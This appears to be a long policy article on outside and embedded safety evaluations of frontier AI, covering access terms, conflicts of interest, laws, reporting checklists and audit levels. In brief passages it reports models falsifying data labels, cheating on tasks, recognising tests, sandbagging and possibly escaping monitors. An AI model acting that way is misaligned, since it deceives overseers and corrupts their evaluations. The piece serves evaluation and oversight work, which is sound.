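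OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both descriptions can be accurate, because METR may see more of one training run than any previous outsider and still have no way of knowing what staff say about the next one.

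### What assessors may report from conversations with staff

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team working under "scoped rules of access". Apollo's staff may talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

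Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI attests to it (formally confirms it) or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week while agents were running. Apollo can ask OpenAI for a formal statement, or look for the gap in the monitoring records if its access covers them. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the story and Apollo can't access the records, Apollo can't publish it, but it can say that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

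This rule guards against error, since the engineer may have misunderstood or be describing another team's system, and it gives readers a formal statement for which they can hold OpenAI responsible. But it also lets the company under assessment decide whether an employee's remark becomes evidence. The rule would be fairer if OpenAI had to answer each request by a fixed date and explain any refusal, and if Apollo published the number of requests and refusals.

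### Conflicts of interest and the final report

OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. In other fields, a cooling-off period is usually a minimum wait before someone may move between a company and the organisation that checks it. Without one, an assessor who hopes to work at OpenAI might judge the company too leniently.

OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who work on site, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI has good reason to check people who will see unreleased models, but it could also cite a vague security concern to exclude a demanding assessor, and readers would never know. An outside body could do the screening instead, or Transluce could report how many people OpenAI rejected.

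Transluce will write its own report, but OpenAI will see it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo has a similar arrangement, under which OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is useful, but the evidence for an unfavourable finding will often be confidential, so OpenAI could still ask to redact it on that ground.

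OpenAI will let Transluce examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but Transluce has also agreed not to publish any results about such models. In METR's pilot, by contrast, the public conclusions were about each company's internal agents. OpenAI's staff may already be using a stronger model than any the public can buy, so Transluce may learn the most about tests of a model it can't discuss publicly. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, first through OpenAI's executives and then directly. The committee oversees OpenAI but belongs to the foundation connected with the company, so it is less independent than a regulator would be.

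*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. Security researchers often allow this, because a published flaw is dangerous until someone repairs it. If Apollo finds a reliable way for an agent to escape a monitor, OpenAI should be able to fix the problem before Apollo publishes. But a second team that tries to reproduce the finding after the repair will fail. OpenAI could preserve the old monitor and model version so that others can still check the result. The agreement should also set a final date for publication, so that a slow repair can't block it indefinitely.

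Apollo's agreement lets it publicly describe the conditions and limits of its own work, a right it calls "meta-transparency". Transluce plans to list the access it requested and what OpenAI approved or refused, following AEF-1, a published standard on evaluators' working conditions. A reader who knows that OpenAI withheld records of a particular period can treat conclusions about that period with caution. The right is less useful when an assessor can't describe a gap without revealing a secret, as happened to METR at Anthropic.

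### The case for working inside the company

Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. According to its *Scheming research*, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but voiced awareness of being tested in 41–51% of samples. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short time, the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

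More time with Astra might not have helped much, because it would still have recognised many of the tests. Someone inside the company can use other evidence, such as the model's behaviour earlier in training or what agents did when staff gave them real work. If a model behaved well in tests it recognised but badly in ordinary use, there would be traces of the bad behaviour in the records of that real work.

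Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before its release. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. An outsider with access only to the model can't test these things. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

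An evaluator can also decline to reach a verdict, as Apollo did when it gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Declining is sometimes the most honest choice, but it can protect the public only if the developer is willing to wait for a better test.

### The case against METR as a check on Anthropic

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues unequivocally that METR is not. The article came out in September, before Anthropic announced the arrangement's details, but its main objections still apply.

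Gyges starts with social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if its staff had to meet the standards for accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated. The article doesn't list the staff who have such ties, so readers can't tell how many of them worked on Anthropic's reports. Gyges suggests that METR have an accounting firm publicly review its conflicts of interest, which would settle the matter better than argument.

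METR's funding raises a related concern. METR takes no payment from the companies and says it depends on donations, but it accepts free tokens, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Gyges also traces ten million dollars of METR's funding through a programme of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. Even without such a plan, METR depends indirectly on people who would gain if Anthropic did well. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but the rule doesn't cover investments by an evaluator's donors.

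METR is also small. Gyges puts its staff at about 35, while Anthropic employs thousands. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is a little over half a year of one person's time. That may be enough to study one question closely, as METR did, but not to monitor Anthropic's agents continuously.

The last objection is about power. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but Gyges expects that Anthropic could remove METR at any time and that METR's staff know this. METR has never claimed a regulator's authority, and its warnings about the limits of its own work are among the best evidence for Gyges's argument.

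METR's critical reviews suggest that it doesn't simply do what Anthropic wants, but they can't show whether it would have been harsher on a company where it knew no one. Embedding evaluators in the company could strengthen these personal ties, since they will share offices with the people whose work they judge. Evaluators could rotate their staff, and a funder with no stake in the industry could pay for a second team to review a sample of the same evidence.

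Apollo Research and Gyges agree more than their conclusions suggest. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. It proposes that developers make specific claims about safety, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. Apollo's own work at OpenAI follows this design. One of the claims is that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. If Apollo finds that this claim is false, it can report that, but only OpenAI can decide to stop using the model.

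### The White House accord

Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators by 31 December 2026. Anthropic has engaged METR, SecureBio and Accenture. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four November agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord. He considers this plausible but says the agreements fall short of what Altman promised.

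A company can engage an auditor by signing a contract, well before the auditor tests anything. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI began in early December and will end in January, and Apollo's four months will run into 2027, so the deadline will pass before either finishes.

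## Written standards for running and reporting agent tests

METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce each work with OpenAI on different terms. Shared written standards would leave each evaluator less to negotiate and let readers see what a report omits. Several organisations have published such standards since 2025, but most are voluntary and few cover agents in detail.

### What the law requires

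In the European Union, the AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, which Fortune (2026) calls "a kind of blueprint", sets out how developers can comply with it. Developers that sign the code accept its Safety and Security chapter for any model that could pose "systemic risks", such as substantial help with cyberattacks.

Appendix 3 of that chapter requires tests to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Reproducibility is therefore an obligation for companies that sign the code. A test of the calendar-library repair lacks internal validity if its scorer rejects working repairs, because the score then reflects a fault in the test. It lacks external validity if agents that pass it still fail at ordinary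 maintenance.

The code also requires that outside evaluators get free access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) covers this access in detail. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Where relevant to the risk and the method, evaluation teams should also get the model's specification, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), training data and earlier test results. Evaluators who monitor a model after its release must get the versions with the fewest safety measures, along with the model's written reasoning.

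However, the code calls only for "appropriate" access and doesn't define what that means in practice. In June 2026, the European Commission was still seeking expert advice on how independent and how well qualified outside evaluators should be (*Call for participants*, 2026).

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how much third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. A developer that used none can comply by reporting that. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, was due to take effect in January 2027. It builds on California's approach, so it will probably create a similar duty.

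Illinois goes further by requiring frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, and the requirement starts in January 2028. A compliance audit checks whether a company follows the rules that apply to it, which doesn't necessarily involve rerunning any agent test.

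### Voluntary standards

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators. It sets minimum conditions for their work, covering independence, access and transparency, and METR staff contributed to it. SecureBio, which tests models' biological abilities and helped develop the standard, has published how it applies each part:

| Part of AEF-1 | SecureBio's practice |
| --- | --- |
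| Access and resources | Asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, and reports publicly if its access was insufficient |
| Conflicts of interest | Takes money from some companies to cover costs, discloses this, and never accepts funding that depends on the result |
| Autonomy | Chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the writing of its public reports |
| Methods and results | Reports the tests, harnesses, tools, settings and model versions it used, and how long it had access |
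| Sensitive information | Removes hazardous or proprietary material, states whether this affects its conclusions, and gives developers no right to remove unfavourable findings |

AEF-1 applies only to evaluators who adopt it. A developer can still insist on stricter terms, as OpenAI did when it kept the legal right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluator must then either refuse the work or, as METR did, disclose the restriction.

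The US standards agency, NIST, published a draft guide, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The international network was still citing the draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the draft as voluntary advice for technical staff at organisations that test models and agents. The draft's three parts cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

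The draft focuses on measuring what models can do. A comment from Princeton University argues that accuracy isn't enough and that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate objective. NIST has since released another draft, AI 200-2, with a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) gives 6 October as the deadline for comments.

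The international network's July guide for third-party evaluators is also only advice. It doesn't cover agent tests, and instead refers readers to NIST's draft, a METR protocol, and work by Rabanser and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues. But the network says many of the guide's practices apply to agents too. The guide advises evaluators to keep full logs and record the model version, the provider and the exact version of the test code. It also advises them to run each item several times, check a sample of automated grades against human judgment, and report uncertainty. According to its glossary, it is best practice to write down the experiments and draft the report before the model arrives.

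The guide's suggested split between tuning and scoring works poorly for long tasks. As a rule of thumb, it proposes using 70–80% of the test items to tune prompts and settings and keeping the rest for the final score. That leaves 200 to 300 items for scoring in a set of 1,000 short questions, but only four to six in a set of 20 long tasks. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, the 95% margin of error on five tasks run once each is about 44 percentage points either way. Agent evaluators would usually do better to tune on a few tasks built for that purpose, as METR does with its small development set.

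STREAM, a 2025 standard mainly for developers, lists the information a company should publish to show that its tests were rigorous. So far it covers chemical and biological weapons. It includes a template for companies and a summary that outsiders can use to assess a published report. Charnock and colleagues cite it as evidence that developers can describe their tests in detail without publishing anything dangerous.

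Much of STREAM would also apply to agent tests. A reader of any test needs to know what it measures, how the scorer works, how the evaluator tried to draw out the model's best performance, how people performed on the same tasks, and how the result affected the company's decision. The guidance on relevance to chemical and biological threats, and on studies of whether AI helps people carry out such work, is more specialised. A version for agents would also need to cover the harness, the environment, the budget, cheating and any human help during a run.

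### A combined checklist

OpenAI's playbook lists six things for evaluators to report, which are the claim, the test's content, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. It doesn't separately list the number of runs per task or error bars, which the international network's guide covers. It also doesn't list the developer's involvement or redactions, both of which AEF-1 covers.

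These omissions matter because even a technically rigorous evaluation can mislead readers if the report is selective or obscure, according to *Audit Cards*, a 2025 proposal for reporting the context of an evaluation. The proposal adds that companies have strong incentives to influence how evaluators report on them.

The table combines the lists and applies them to METR's report on Sol:

| Item | What a report should state | What METR's report on Sol states |
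| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | What the evaluator concludes, and about what | Sol is not significantly beyond the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research |
| Tasks | What work they involve, how many there are and who can see them | The name of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which METR describes elsewhere |
| Model version | The exact version, reasoning setting and safeguards | OpenAI supplied a final and a "railfree" version, but not which one produced the horizon |
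| Harness | Its name, version, prompts and tools | The name, ReAct |
| Budget | Tokens, time, money and attempts | Nothing |
| Number of runs | Runs per task, and how many the evaluator excluded or repeated | Nothing |
| Error bars | An interval, and which sources of variation it covers | 95% intervals for two of the three horizons |
| Validity checks | How the evaluator looked for cheating, contamination, refusals, faulty tasks, sandbagging and test awareness, and how these changed the score | A definition of cheating, two examples, its effect on the horizon, and a remark that Sol reasoned about the evaluation |
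| Developer involvement | Who paid, supplied material, gave advice and approved the report | The confidentiality agreement, what OpenAI supplied, and its right to approve the post |
| Redactions | What kind of material is missing, who removed it and whether it matters | OpenAI's review changed no conclusions, but no list of what it removed, if anything |

METR describes its usual procedure on its website. If it followed that procedure for Sol, it ran each task six times, with a token budget it judged large enough that the agent did not run short. But METR's report doesn't confirm either point. An evaluator could remove this doubt in one sentence by naming the version of the procedure it used and listing any departures from it.

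Sol's horizon is 11.3 or 71 hours depending on how cheating runs are scored, but METR reports neither how many runs involved cheating nor on which tasks. Without revealing any task's content, it could publish a table showing the number of honest successes, cheating runs and failures for each range of task lengths. Readers could then estimate how other scoring rules would change the horizon. They would still need the transcripts to check whether METR had classified the runs correctly.

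OpenAI's playbook recommends this kind of disclosure. Citing METR's result for GPT-5.4, it asks evaluators to show which successes they disqualified and why.

ReAct is also an imperfect harness for supporting METR's conclusion that Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. ReAct suits comparisons with earlier models, but this conclusion is about the best Sol can do, for which the playbook recommends the strongest realistic harness. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, but METR's report doesn't mention any Codex runs. The report also doesn't name the benchmarks whose scores OpenAI shared, or give the scores, so a reader can't judge how strongly they support the conclusion.

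The report does best on the developer's involvement, although it doesn't mention that METR took no payment.

OpenAI sells access to Sol, so an outside team could run it on METR's 34 public tasks and look for similar cheating. That team could not repeat the tests of the railfree version or reproduce the horizon measured on the full suite.

Even a complete report may leave out the most useful statistics. NIST's AI 800-3, a companion document on uncertainty, favours generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In many cases, this method measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. NIST demonstrated it with 22 AI models on three sets of questions, so the advantage may be smaller with a few dozen agent tasks. Checklists also suit some tests better than others. According to the AI Security Institute, the international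 network has not settled how flexible a report template should be. If an evaluation gives one agent a single research question for a week, a success rate isn't useful, but the report should include a log of human help.

### Levels of access

The checklist includes which version of a model the evaluator had, but not everything the evaluator could do with it. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three aspects: the model, information about the model, and time. They then propose three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before:

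| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Prompts, answers and written reasoning, including versions without safety training and with filters switched off | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, details of safeguards, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks tokens, and the probability of each token | Detailed methods of the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
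| AL3 | The model's internal activity, and full control over further training | Contents of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Deeper access to a model, such as to its token probabilities, can reduce the number of answers an evaluator needs. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of picking the right answer to a multiple-choice question. If the evaluator can see the probabilities, one response reveals the 30%. Otherwise, the evaluator has to ask repeatedly, and 100 answers give an estimate with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Token probabilities help much less on long agent tasks, because success depends on thousands of tokens and on how the environment responds.

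Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is probably the strongest reason to give evaluators of agents deeper access. An evaluator at AL1 can only read what a model writes, which may not reveal sandbagging. Further training may draw out abilities the model was hiding, and tools that examine its internal activity may detect the underperformance. Charnock and colleagues found no case before January 2026 in which outside evaluators had full internal access to a closed model. Goodfire's work at OpenAI may come closer to that level of access.

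Time is often the tightest limit. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR needs at least one to two weeks just to complete its runs, and investigating a faulty task or an unexpected form of cheating takes longer. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that differs from the one tested. More access of one kind can't fully make up for a lack of another. An evaluator with the complete training data but only three days would have no time to use it.

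Charnock and colleagues believe the three levels match the EU code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, though they accept that others may read the code differently. They think developers can achieve AL2 today. Because they relied on published accounts, they may have missed access that evaluators had but nobody disclosed.

An evaluator should list its access in full instead of reporting only a level, because different schemes define the levels differently. Brundage and colleagues published their scheme in the same month as Charnock and colleagues, and the two papers share two authors. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores from which token probabilities are computed, in the lowest level of "black-box" access. Charnock and colleagues classify logits as "grey-box" access, one step up.

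Agreeing on evaluators' access before the work starts also helps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends giving evaluators inside a company the same access as its senior staff who do similar work. Clear rights would make it harder for a developer to restrict access once an evaluator starts following up a worrying finding.

### Levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues look at a broader question: how much confidence readers should have in an auditor's conclusions about a whole company. They propose four AI Assurance Levels:

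| Level | Duration | Typical work | What the auditor could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Running the auditor's own tests, reviewing documents and interviewing key staff | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Repeating some of the company's own tests, and checking that the tested model is the one in use | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
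| AAL-3, high | Several years | Continuous monitoring, with authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Checks by separate teams, verification of hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, infeasible for now. They think AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

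METR's work on Sol is closest to AAL-1 because it depended heavily on information from OpenAI. At AAL-2, an auditor could have rerun a sample of the benchmarks whose scores OpenAI shared and reported whether it got the same results.

Repeating a company's test can confirm that the company ran it as described, but it can't show that the test was good, as Claude Opus 4.5's results on CORE-Bench showed. A useful AAL-2 audit of an agent would therefore include at least one harness that the company didn't choose.

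Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold. This could happen often for agents, because a new model version, a change in the harness or a larger budget can each raise performance enough to overturn a reassuring conclusion. An auditor could state in advance which changes require a new test, such as any update that raises the agent's score on a few reference tasks by more than a set amount.

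Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI, the nonprofit institute that Brundage leads, helped write the proposal. Some of these organisations would gain work if companies had to hire auditors, which is a reason to check the proposal's cost estimates and recommended levels against those of people who would pay for the audits. At AAL-3, the proposal requires someone other than the company to pay the auditor. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) covers how to separate payment from evaluation in practice, including how to collect money into a fund and distribute it to qualified evaluators.

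### Developers' reasons for limiting outside tests

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, sees outside assessment as a complement to internal work. Companies' own teams first assess whether a model has dangerous abilities, then whether the safeguards are adequate. Third parties can support either stage "where appropriate" by confirming a result, making the methods more robust or adding expertise the company lacks.

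This approach lets companies hire specialists where they are most useful and avoid paying for outside tests of routine updates. It also lets them decide which results outsiders check. A company may be least willing to commission an outside test when it expects a bad result, and none of the voluntary standards can force it to. A law like the one in Illinois makes audits mandatory but doesn't specify how much agent testing they should include.

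Developers also have security concerns. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a closed model's design, and an evaluator who works for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. Other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, access logs and document rooms on the company's premises. Charnock and colleagues think these measures, along with keeping the model on the developer's own servers, would make the risks of AL2 acceptable. Setting up these measures takes staff time, which is scarce just before a release.

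### Withholding test content

Evaluators keep some transcripts private because a record of an agent breaking into a simulated company network could also serve as instructions for attacking a real one. They also keep harmless tasks private so that the tasks are less likely to end up in models' training data.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* treats maximum transparency as the starting point and asks for enough detail for others to repeat the evaluation or its methods where feasible. An evaluator who follows this approach has to justify each omission. For example, if the tasks contain working exploits, that is a good reason to withhold the tasks, but not the budget or the number of runs.

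To protect its tests, SecureBio keeps one set of tasks that it shares with nobody and compares models' scores on it with their scores on the rest. It adds canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that help reveal whether tasks have leaked. It doesn't give companies the solutions, and it reports only overall scores, so that developers can't work on the particular tasks their models failed.

Withholding results for individual tasks makes an evaluation harder to check. Outsiders could recalculate METR's time horizons because METR publishes those results. With only an overall score, they can't test another way of weighting the tasks or see whether a few tasks determined the score. SecureBio's caution is easier to justify for biological weapons than for repairs to a software library. An evaluator who needs similar protection could share the task-level results with a second evaluator in confidence.

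A developer can also learn about private tasks by running the test on its own servers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements don't protect evaluators' material well enough. AVERI has piloted a way to address this with Google. In a post about the pilot, quoted by MINT Research, three Google DeepMind staff write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

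Hiding a test task from the model's developer is harder when the test involves an agent. A single run may send hundreds of requests to the model, each containing files, tool results and parts of the task. Hiding only the first prompt would do little if the developer could reconstruct the task from the other requests. The evaluator would have to protect the whole exchange and still keep a full transcript to check for cheating afterwards.
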